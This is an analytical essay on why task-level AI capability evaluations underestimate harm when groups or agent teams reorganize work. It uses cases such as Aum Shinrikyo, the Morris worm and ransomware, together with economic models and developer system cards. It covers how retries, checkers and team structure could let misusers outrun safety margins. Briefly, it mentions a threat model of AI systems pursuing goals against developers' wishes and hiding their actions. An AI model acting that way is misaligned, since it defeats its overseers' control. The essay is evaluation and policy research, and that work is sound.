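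Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, puts more weight on practical skill than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does. At the study's launch, reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that suitably trained people could follow written instructions for chemical weapons, whereas the biological work required a "hands-on feel". If Aum's staff lacked that skill, a hands-on test of each person would have revealed it, though a written test would not. If leadership and working conditions were to blame, as in Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation, even a good hands-on test of individuals could have missed the problem. Aum had both weaknesses, so its failure cannot show which was decisive.

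After the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to a University of Maryland retrospective. Those predictions did not come true. The forecasters considered the attackers' intentions and the available technology but gave too little weight to how hard it is to build a group that could use it.

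Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not think AI lowers this barrier. In a 2024 podcast from George Mason University, she argued that new tools create problems of their own, which take new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable generalization from earlier technologies, but unlike most laboratory tools, an AI model can also answer questions about how to use it. Her view also predates the models that Anthropic treated in 2026 as able to help with known weapons. The history shows that poor management and the need for unwritten skill stopped earlier groups, but these obstacles may not always stop later ones.

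### A harm that needed no organization

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got in through flaws in common utility programs, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the program infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. University experts removed it at most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage, though GAO thought a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

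A task-level evaluation would have worked well here. Anyone who tested the program on a handful of connected machines the day before its release would have seen it break in and spread, and could have predicted the disruption. Morris needed no partners, because the program copied itself and many of the machines shared the same flaws. He also didn't need his victims to do anything, whereas a ransomware group needs them to negotiate, buy cryptocurrency and pay.

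In May 2017, WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself, locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. It was one of the most disruptive attacks of its time, but it failed as a way of making money. Oosthoek and colleagues describe it as poorly coded, with a payment system that was not ready for business. A test of how well it spread would have predicted the disruption but not how little money it made.

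### The trouble with choosing cases afterwards

These cases are all famous because of how they turned out, so they are a poor sample. Suppose researchers in 1996 had demonstrated 100 new kinds of attack, and five later caused serious harm. A test that flagged all 100 as dangerous would have been wrong 95 times, but someone who later studied only the five would conclude that the test had worked perfectly and that people had been wrong to ignore it. Choosing cases for their long delays similarly makes organization look more important than it usually is. The Morris worm is a counterexample, but one case does not show how common such cases are.

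Too much else was changing. When Young and Yung began their work, around 1995, most home computers were offline most of the time. By 2019 companies could hardly function without their networks, so a criminal could do far more damage by locking them. Law enforcement affected the outcomes too. Japanese police arrested Aum's leaders in 1995, and nobody knows what the cult would have learned with another ten years.

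The comparisons that hold more of this constant are therefore the most informative. The comparison of LockBit's income before and after the takedown covers a single year, with the same technology and largely the same victims. The comparison of lone operators with rental groups is weaker because it spans several years, and the comparison of 1989 with 2020 is weaker still. A fairer back-test would start from a list made at the time, such as every attack presented at the 1996 conference where Young and Yung spoke. It would then follow each attack for twenty years, including those that never led to harm.

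## When task scores predict what a group can do

Testing the Morris worm on a few connected machines would have given a good idea of the damage it went on to do, but testing Young and Yung's encryption would have shown almost nothing about how much ransomware gangs later earned with it. Some simple notation helps explain the difference.

Let c be an AI model's ability on the test tasks, and let o be the organizational form of the group that uses it. The group's harm-relevant output is f(c, o). Depending on the threat model, this could be the number of networks the group takes over in a year, the money it extorts or the chance that its plan works. Evaluators pick some form o₀, often a single model working alone in a scaffold, and estimate f(c, o₀). If the group arranges its work in another way, o₁, the evaluation misses

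f(c, o₁) − f(c, o₀),

which is the change in output when the group reorganizes and keeps the same model. For the Morris worm this was about zero, since the program did everything itself. For ransomware it was probably large. It can also be negative, because a badly run group may do worse than the model would alone.

### Ability and organization as complements

A group can gain from reorganizing without AI having anything to do with it. A gang that finds a better manager will probably earn more whatever software it uses. What matters for AI evaluations is whether a better model is worth more in the new organization than in the old one:

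f(c′, o′) − f(c, o′) > f(c′, o) − f(c, o).

Here c′ is a higher level of ability than c, and o′ is the new form. The left side is what the better model adds in the new form, and the right side is what it adds in the old one. If the inequality holds, ability and organization are complements in the strict economic sense. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) used this kind of reasoning to explain why manufacturers were adopting advanced equipment and new forms of organization together. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) gives the general definition and credits the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth.

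Suppose a gang extorts $100,000 a year. If it started using an AI model but kept its old way of working, it would extort $120,000. If it reorganized without the model, it would extort only $90,000, because the new arrangement creates more routine work than its members can handle. If it reorganized and used the model, it would extort $300,000. The model therefore adds $20,000 under the old way of working and $210,000 under the new one. An uplift trial that kept the old way of working would measure only the $20,000.

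The gang might never find the better combination, because reorganizing on its own loses money. Milgrom and Roberts similarly argue that companies can end up worse off when they copy only part of a successful rival's system. That obstacle gives defenders some time, but probably not much once one group succeeds and others can copy it. Testing whether the inequality holds requires all four numbers, so an experiment has to vary the model and the organization separately.

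### Ten steps in a row

Some work is worth little unless every part of it goes right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model of such work after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving aside capital and scale, expected output in the model is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task on average. If any mistake makes the product worthless, q is simply the chance of doing that task correctly.

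Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The group then adds a checker who catches and fixes half of the errors before the next step begins. Each step now succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. The model would still score 80% on a test of separate steps.

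| Model's success rate per step | All ten steps, no checker | All ten steps, checker halves errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

The checker adds most in the middle of the table, because a very weak model still fails with it and a very strong one does well without it. Whether the checker and a better model are complements also depends on the starting point. Improving the model from 50% to 80% adds about 11 percentage points without the checker and 29 with it, so they are complements in this range. Improving it from 80% to 95% adds 49 points without the checker and only 43 with it, so they are not complements here, and organization does not always magnify the effect of a better model.

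Adding a checker departs from Kremer's model, which rules out replacing quality with quantity (two mediocre chefs do not make one good one). For some kinds of work, quantity can replace quality. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) considers people who judge whether projects are good, each accepting a given kind of project with probability p. If either of two people can approve a project, the pair accepts it with probability p(2 − p). If both must approve, the probability is p². Suppose each person accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Under the first rule, the pair accepts 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones. Under the second, it accepts 64% of the good and 4% of the bad. The paper shows that an organization can screen perfectly if it can afford enough suitably arranged reviewers and each does better than chance.

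Current AI agents come close to failing that condition. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. They completed 39% of the chains without a mistake along the way, close to the 36% that multiplication predicts (0.95²⁰). But when the models judged whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. A second copy of the same model may be an especially poor checker. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found that two copies of one model both failed on 90% of the missions on which either did.

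An outside check helped more. Cuadron and Gupta used hidden tests to find failures, told the agent only that verification had failed, and let it try one repair. Agents fixed a third to a half of their mistakes this way, and the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was smaller than simple multiplication would suggest because some repairs broke code that had worked before, and agents had already been fixing some mistakes without help. The rise from 11% to 35% in the illustration is therefore probably optimistic for software. In a break-in, the outside check is often built in, because trying a stolen password shows whether it works.

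### A hundred attempts at one step

When checking whether an attempt worked takes no extra work, it is also worthwhile to try again. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of getting into a network on each attempt. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would probably see no successes.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again for the same reason. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a small model solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% when it had 10,000 attempts at each. If every problem had offered the same independent 0.02% chance, the second figure would have been about 86%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the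 shortfall to problems with a very small chance of success, which hold down the average even though the chance of continued failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially. Stronger models also fall short. The coding agents in the BOBA experiment completed 71% of chains with eight attempts, while independent attempts would have given more than 99%.

The 2% could similarly be an average over five equally common kinds of network, with a 10% chance against one kind and no chance against the other four. A hundred attempts at a single network would then succeed almost always if it were the vulnerable kind and never otherwise, which is 20% overall rather than 87%. For less extreme cases, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives the formula

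Pass@K = E[1 − (1 − p)ᴷ],

which is the average chance of at least one success in K attempts when p varies between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With an average p of 2% and K = 100, a moderate spread (α = 1, β = 49) gives 67% and a wide one (α = 0.1, β = 4.9) gives 27%.

This sort of correlation does a lot to protect a particular hospital, but almost nothing to stop a group that is willing to attack any hospital. If the group makes one attempt at each of 100 different networks, about 20 of them will be the vulnerable kind, and it has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. The correlation would protect all hospitals only if they shared a defence that the model could not beat.

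The 87% also depends on recognizing a correct answer, which can be harder than producing one. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 83% to 98%. The accuracy of common methods for choosing among the answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Using several models doesn't solve this either. On 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model.

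*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect check puts a ceiling on accuracy that more attempts cannot raise. If 2% of attempts succeed and the check also passes 2% of the failures, about half of what it passes is wrong. This limit matters little for passwords, but it matters a great deal for a biological agent because a group may have no safe way to test whether the agent works.

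Failed attempts can also get a group shut out. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and shut the group out for good. The group's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%, no matter how many times it is willing to try. A test without active defenders leaves out this limit.

### When AI pays only for a run of steps

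A group can also change which steps it does together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose workers have to check AI output only at the end of an unbroken run of AI steps. Adding a step to the run makes failure more likely but requires no extra checking.

Suppose a job has five steps, each of which takes a person an hour. Checking an AI's output also takes an hour, whether it covers one step or all five. If the output is wrong, the AI tries again, which takes no time apart from another check. For a single step, AI never saves time, because checking takes as long as doing the work. For all five together, the expected checking time is 1/q⁵ hours, where q is the AI's success rate per step. At 60%, doing everything by hand is still faster. At 80%, the AI can do all five steps with about three hours of checking, and at 90% with 1.7 hours.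 Someone who timed the steps separately would conclude that AI saves no time at any of these success rates.

Some evidence suggests that real work follows this pattern. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI was more likely to perform a step if it also performed the steps next to it. Workflows used AI less when the steps that suit it were scattered than when they were clustered. Part of the analysis relies on a language model's guess at the order of tasks in each occupation, but the results were similar for business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

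In their model, small improvements in AI may have little effect until they make a different way of organizing work worthwhile, and then the whole arrangement changes at once. Task scores could therefore rise smoothly while a group's output stays flat and then jumps, so weaker abilities might not give early warning of dangerous ones.

### A step that nobody can supply

None of these arrangements helps if one step is impossible. In the O-ring model, a single q of zero makes the whole product zero. So if every organization capable of some harm needs a certain step, the model can't do it, and the group can't buy a substitute for the missing ability, then f(c, o) is about zero for every o. In that case, a failed test on that step rules the harm out.

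The best defence of task-level evaluation is that a group can't cause a harm if every route to it needs a step that the model can't provide and nobody sells. This argument covers organizations that nobody has thought of, and evaluators can make it without testing any of them. A nuclear weapon is the clearest case because it needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model can't produce by giving advice and which nobody sells openly. But a test of the model supports only the claim about the model. The claims that every route needs the step and that nobody sells it require evidence about the world, and groups have several ways of making them false.

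Groups can buy what they lack. Kremer notes that firms get around weak local suppliers through trade or by making the input themselves. McDonald's, for example, arranged its own beef production in Russia when it could neither buy good enough beef there nor import it. Ransomware affiliates who can't break into a network can buy access from a broker, so a model that fails every break-in test could still be useful to them if it helped with the rest of the attack. Biological skill is harder to buy, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks suggest. Lacking it is therefore a stronger barrier, though that barrier would weaken if models became good at coaching people through laboratory work.

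A group can also skip a step. Ransomware gangs could pressure even companies with good backups by threatening to publish stolen files. AISI's models skipped a step on the Zero Energy network when a misconfigured router let them past the outer machines.

A group can also redesign the work to make a difficult step easier. A gang that can't reliably enter a chosen network may be able to try hundreds of networks and keep whatever it gets. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, describes another possibility, in which machines take over some of people's tasks and people do the remaining ones better because they can spend all their time on them. A group could therefore improve at a step it used to do badly because AI had taken over everything else. This makes a difficult step a much less secure bottleneck than an impossible one.

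On this evidence, the defence is strong for scarce physical materials, plausible for hands-on laboratory skill, and weak for most cybercrime, where criminals can buy the missing parts in an active market. It can also stop working even if the model doesn't change, as happened when Bitcoin made ransoms easier to collect.

### Why testing more organizations gives only a lower bound

Where no such bottleneck exists, evaluators could test several ways of organizing the work and report the highest result. Testing more of them can raise that figure but never lower it, so it remains a lower bound on what the best organization could do with the model.

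*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes the same problem for dangerous-capability tests in general. In its model, the result of an evaluation is the highest level of danger that any test detects. The model excludes false alarms, so this result can be below the true level but never above it. The chance that the tests detect nothing above some level y is e^(−S), where S is the combined sensitivity of the tests between y and the true level. This chance is about 14% if S is 2 and about 2% if S is 4. If there are no tests in that range, S is zero and evaluators are certain to miss any danger above y. An untested organizational form leaves such a gap, which more tests of a single model working alone do not fill.

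If each of ten steps can be done by a person, a model or both together, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign the work, even before anyone decides where to put the checks or how often to retry. Demirer, Horton and colleagues show, however, that a firm can find its cheapest arrangement without trying every one, provided it knows the steps and how well people and AI do each. Evaluators could use similar methods to search for the most dangerous arrangement of a known list of steps.

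But reorganizing can change the list of tasks. In the five-step example, checking the output of the whole run is a task that did not exist when a person did every step. Renting out ransomware created many more tasks for its developers, who had to recruit affiliates, split the proceeds and keep a good enough reputation that people would work with them. A programmer who attacked victims alone did none of these tasks, so a threat model based on lone programmers would have left them out.

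In the notation above, c is a set of scores, one for each task on the evaluators' list. If o₁ requires a task that is not on the list, the scores do not determine f(c, o₁), even if all are exact. For example, a model with perfect scores on encryption and break-ins could be excellent or hopeless at choosing trustworthy criminal partners.

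## Which organizational conditions current evaluations include

Few well-known AI tests include anything like choosing a partner, asking a colleague for information or waiting for a manager's approval. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring and comparing AI models. Only 23% included any of six basic conditions of working in an organization.

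### Technical and organizational difficulty

Barres and colleagues distinguish technical difficulty from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker has the goal, the materials and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people or fit the work around their work.

One example is a human resources employee who must work out the official start dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered among a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources conflict, some information is confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first. The task would be much easier for an AI model that received all the facts in one prompt.

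The table lists the six conditions, with an invented example of each from a ransomware group and the number of benchmarks that include it.

| Condition | What it covers | Example in a ransomware group | Benchmarks (of 522) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the work depends on other people's work | An affiliate can't start until a broker has sold it access | 19 (4%) |
| Information structure | Who has the knowledge, whether sources agree and whether anyone can write it down | Only the negotiator knows what the victim has offered | 66 (13%) |
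| Authority structure | Who may decide, approve or overrule | The developers must approve any discount on the ransom | 27 (5%) |
| Temporal structure | Deadlines, waiting and the order of work | The group must finish before the victim's staff return on Monday | 34 (7%) |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want the same thing, and what they gain or lose | An affiliate could keep the whole ransom | 44 (8%) |
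| Environmental dynamism | What changes while the work is under way | The victim disconnects its network halfway through | 45 (9%) |

The sample combines benchmarks from two public indices, award-winning or specially featured papers at six research conferences, and tests that at least two of five large AI developers reported for their main models. For each condition, Barres and colleagues recorded whether a benchmark's authors mention it, claim that the test includes it, or measure it separately.

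Suppose a benchmark puts a model in charge of buying office supplies. It mentions authority if its description includes the fact that real employees need approval for large purchases. It claims authority if the model has to get approval during the test. It measures authority if the results include how often the model failed to get approval, separately from its other mistakes. About 60% of the benchmarks mention at least one organizational condition, 23% claim one and 16% measure one. Most of the researchers who design these benchmarks are therefore aware of organizational conditions, but they usually leave them out of the tests.

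Measuring a condition separately matters because a single overall score doesn't explain why a model failed. τ²-bench (Barres et al.), a customer service benchmark, compares a model that does everything itself with the same model guiding a simulated customer through some of the steps. When the models had to guide the customer, success fell by 18% for one OpenAI model and 25% for another. Both models are now old, but evaluators could use the same design for dangerous tasks, keeping the technical problem roughly constant while changing who does which steps.

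Benchmarks that include an organizational condition tend to cover it narrowly. All 27 that involve authority use formal authority, most often a written policy that the model must follow. In only four benchmarks, a colleague holds some of the necessary knowledge. Tacit knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers very important in biological weapons programmes, appears in two.

Coverage is improving. Only 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 claims to include any of the conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 (33%) published between January and October 2026. Part of the increase is because recent versions of the public indices favour tests of AI agents. Researchers have also built many organizational tests that attract less attention. Barres and colleagues picked 523 conference benchmarks for looking organizational or using games, and 77% of these claim to include at least one condition.

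### How far the survey applies to dangerous capabilities

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded the benchmarks from their papers and had to support every "yes" with an exact quotation. A second run on 40 benchmarks agreed with the first on 94% of the claims. However, nearly all the answers were "no", which makes high agreement likely even by chance. Across the full sample, the model answered "yes" to about 7.5% of the questions about claims, and two coders who said "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 86% of the time. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent, since both runs could make the same mistakes. Papers may not describe everything in the test, so the survey could miss some conditions.

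Two of the four authors work for Mercor, which sells evaluation data and would benefit if developers wanted new kinds of tests. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendations, though the definitions and prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the coding.

The sample is also mostly tests of useful work. It excludes internal evaluations that developers haven't publicly described, which probably removes many dangerous-capability tests. The 23% is therefore only a rough guide to how often dangerous-capability tests include organizational conditions.

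A more basic limit for predicting harm is that Barres and colleagues take the division of work as given. They ask whether a test shows how well a model would perform in an existing organization, not what people could achieve by building a new one around it. Their coding rules also exclude helpers that the tested agent creates, so if an agent split a break-in among 20 copies of itself, the copies would not count as colleagues.

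Evaluations can sometimes reasonably leave out organizational conditions. A test with no colleagues or approvals might closely match the situation of a small criminal group, which can give its agent every password it has and let it act alone. The same test would exaggerate how useful the agent is to a hospital that makes it wait for approval before changing a patient's record.

### Gains that do not come from the base model

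Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at GovAI, argue in *Position* that a model's abilities before release are becoming a less complete guide to risk. They attribute this to "non-model gains", which are improvements that don't depend on a better base model, and describe three kinds that already exist.

Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing power while it works, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. This is not an organizational change, because the same model can do the same job alone with more computing power. It becomes partly organizational if the extra computing power is used to run several agents that divide the work.

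Systems gain is the improvement that comes from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, scaffolds and training for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. A scaffold that assigns one agent to search for flaws and another to check them changes how work is organized, while giving one agent a debugger does not. Systems gain therefore includes the effects of some new organizational forms, but evaluators who report only results with and without a scaffold can't tell how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

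Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers don't have, such as classified data, specialized hardware or a government's expertise. These assets are resources, not ways of organizing work, but a group often needs the right organization to obtain and use them. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, showed that documents are less useful without experienced staff.

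Goemans and colleagues also discuss gains that may become important later, including robot bodies that could let models act physically, continual learning that could let them improve after release, and diffusion effects. The first two are not organizational in themselves, but diffusion effects are, because they arise when many people and organizations use AI systems that interact. For example, if most banks relied on the same model, one subtle flaw could affect all of them, and automated trading agents could pass a failure from one firm to the next. Testing a single model would not show how likely such failures are.

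None of these categories quite fits a group of people who rearrange their own work around an unchanged model. If a gang moves its members from writing malicious software to negotiating ransoms, it adds no computing power, scaffold or restricted asset, and it doesn't need AI to be widespread. A developer could therefore test for all three categories and still miss the gain from reorganizing.

Some types of gain are also easier to forecast than others. Inference gain is the most promising to predict because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing power and performance. Goemans and colleagues consider systems gain harder to extrapolate, and they think it is difficult to establish even the current level of gain from assets and diffusion. Evaluators are therefore generally least able to predict from a trend the types of gain that depend most on organization.

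The main objection is that the base model still limits what any of these additions can achieve. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, and a scaffold around a weak model often fails, like the checker in the ten-step attack with a 50% success rate per step. Goemans and colleagues accept that model tests remain necessary, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still need the best models.

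The reply is convincing for harms already within reach of the best models, but it doesn't show how large the organizational gains are. Goemans and colleagues suggest that complex systems may gain more from a better model than simple ones do, which would make ability and organization complements, but they do not measure this difference.

### What developers report about teams

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. In August 2026, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reported in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that these cards contained almost no tests of several agents together. The only examples he named were basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses.

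That count was slightly too low, because Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already included separate single-agent and multi-agent results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. According to R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% in the multi-agent version. But BrowseComp tests ordinary research, so Anderson's conclusion about dangerous capabilities still holds.

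Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) describes two ways of organizing agents. In one, five or ten agents with the same tools all see the full task and message each other, while one of them coordinates. In the other, a lead agent can create any number of helpers, and each helper receives only the information that the lead or another agent sends it. Anthropic compared both with a single agent, changing the organizational form but not the model, which comes much closer to measuring f(c, o₁) − f(c, o₀) than an ordinary benchmark does.

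Anthropic ran these comparisons on BrowseComp and on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Neither benchmark involves attacking a network or designing a pathogen. Outside the system cards, Anthropic has had 45 agents search for software flaws together, which is more directly relevant to misuse. Anthropic evidently knows how to run such tests, but it does not regularly use them to decide whether a model is dangerous.

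The definitions of some capability thresholds mention teams. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a scarce, world-leading specialist. The team would have to manage the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. The automated tests for this threshold in the Opus 5 card are much narrower. They cover the design and modelling of RNA sequences and predictions about the outer shells of viruses. In the terms of Barres and colleagues, these tests do not measure the team that the threshold mentions.

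Anthropic had already placed Mythos 5 below the threshold. It placed Opus 5 below the threshold too because it had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but if Anthropic underestimated what a team could do with Mythos 5, the same error may affect its judgment of Opus 5.

Anthropic's threat model for AI systems that act against their developer's wishes depends even more on organizational conditions. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. A company could meet the first two conditions by changing how it uses a model, without changing the model itself.

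Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card goes further in evaluating groups of people. Its results, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), include an exercise in which teams, including experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), used the model to work on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the results that teams had produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought they could not have completed it in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

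This exercise tests people and a model together, so it includes much that an automated test leaves out. But the estimates of time saved are judgments, and the quoted results compare different models rather than different ways of organizing a team. The teams also had operational problems, partly caused by the software around the model. A group that fixed them might get better results from the same model, so even a test of whole teams gives only a lower bound on what a team could do with it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that this method will give advance warning when somebody learns to work around the models' weaknesses.

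There is less evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anderson found at most Vending Bench Arena in their cards, but he wrote before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do without human help, so it doesn't directly address what a reorganized human group could do with it. Goemans and colleagues wrote in June that interactions among agents could create risks "not foreseen in current risk management frameworks" and called for better multi-agent evaluations. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they are unlikely to have overlooked extensive tests of this kind in their own company's framework.

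### What existing tests already cover

The lack of team tests matters when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons. Developers don't need a team test if a single agent already meets the threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold, and showing that ten copies could do more would not have changed that finding.

Existing methods include more of the surrounding organization than the word "task" suggests. Scaffolds can divide work among agents, and simulated networks link many steps into one attack and can include automated defences. The experts who directed Astra tried one way for skilled people to work with a model. Red teams, groups of experts who try to make a model do something harmful, can invent ways of working that the test didn't specify. But few such groups exist, and Anthropic may skip expensive studies such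 as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

Some tests cover a complete operation. Anthropic checks whether an agent can run an online influence campaign by itself, and found that Opus 5 without its safety training was well below the level needed to do this. The result is useful evidence about whether a model could replace a propaganda office, but weaker evidence about what an existing office could do if its staff used the model for writing and research and spent their own time on planning.

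A developer can also allow for what it has not tested by leaving a safety margin. Anthropic says it is hard to be certain whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies safeguards to Opus 5 as if the model can. This margin protects against many errors at once, including those that come from organizational forms nobody has thought of.

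How much a safety margin protects depends on its size. Suppose a developer thinks serious danger begins when a group can take over 60 of 100 test networks, and adds safeguards once a single agent can take over 30. The margin is large enough if a reorganized group can take over at most twice as many networks as a single agent using the same model. If the group can take over three times as many, a model that takes over 25 networks alone would get no extra safeguards, although a reorganized group could take over 75. To choose the margin well, the developer needs an estimate of how much groups gain by reorganizing, and tests of a single agent don't provide one.

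The table below shows how far each type of evaluation usually covers the six conditions, based on the examples discussed so far. The last row shows whether evaluators compare different ways of dividing the work. The column on agent teams describes tests of ordinary work because developers have published few team tests of dangerous abilities.

| Condition | Question sets | Single-agent tasks | Simulated networks | Human trials and expert exercises | Agent-team tests |
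|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | No | Rarely | No, one agent does every step | Yes, if people work in teams | Yes |
| Information structure | No | Sometimes, mostly conflicting sources | Partly, the agent must find information on other machines | Yes, if team members know different things | Yes, if helpers see only part of the task |
| Authority structure | No | Sometimes, mostly written rules | Only technical access rights | Rarely | Partly, a lead agent may direct others |
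| Temporal structure | No | Rarely | Rarely | Partly, through time limits | Partly, agents wait for messages |
| Incentive structure | No | Rarely | No | Rarely | Only in competitive tests |
| Environmental dynamism | No | Sometimes | Partly, through automated defences | Rarely | Partly, agents change shared work |
| Different divisions of work | No | Only through scaffolds | Only through scaffolds | Rarely | Yes, in Anthropic's comparisons |

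## What teams of AI agents can do beyond a single agent

If ten AI agents do the same job without communicating, most of their advantage over a single agent can be calculated as the effect of making ten separate attempts. A team of agents that communicate can gain more, because one agent's results can change what the others do next.

Suppose ten people are looking for a lost dog in a forest. They can search ten areas at once (parallel search), and someone who knows the streams can search those (specialization). If one person clears a path or finds paw prints, the others can use the path or follow the prints (shared tools and findings). A second person can look at the prints and point out that they belong to a fox (checking). If everyone marks where they have been on a shared map, they can avoid covering the same valley twice, and the evening volunteers can continue where the afternoon volunteers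 stopped (memory of the project's state).

AI agents specialize differently from people because copies of one model start with the same training. One copy can become better than another at part of a job only through what it has read or built since the job began. Written records also matter more to agents than to people, because an agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view and loses what it has learned when its run ends unless it has written it down. A shared record also gives each agent a single place to look. Talking to every other agent quickly becomes impractical as a team grows, since 45 agents form 990 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500.

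Teams of AI agents have produced impressive work, but it is much harder to tell what the teamwork contributed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the 100,000-line compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. But one agent might have done the same in 2,000 sessions, one after another. A fair comparison would hold the model and the amount of computing constant and change only whether the agents work together.

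### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could coordinate on a forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also used its standard method, in which each agent searches an assigned section of code without communicating with the others.

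Using the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The team also used more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), 27 million compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used about 310,000, so the team was about three times as efficient.

Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, but roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when counting only flaws in the core code. By a rough calculation, the team used about 200,000 tokens for each of these flaws, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents, even though the team's figure includes everything it wrote while searching elsewhere. But the independent agents found so few flaws that luck could account for much of the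 difference.

Most of the team's measured advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search, which doesn't require teamwork. Anthropic didn't run a third group of 45 independent agents that could search anywhere, so nobody can tell how much the forum, the reviews and the shared tools added. They may still have mattered, since independent agents with a free choice might all have picked the same files.

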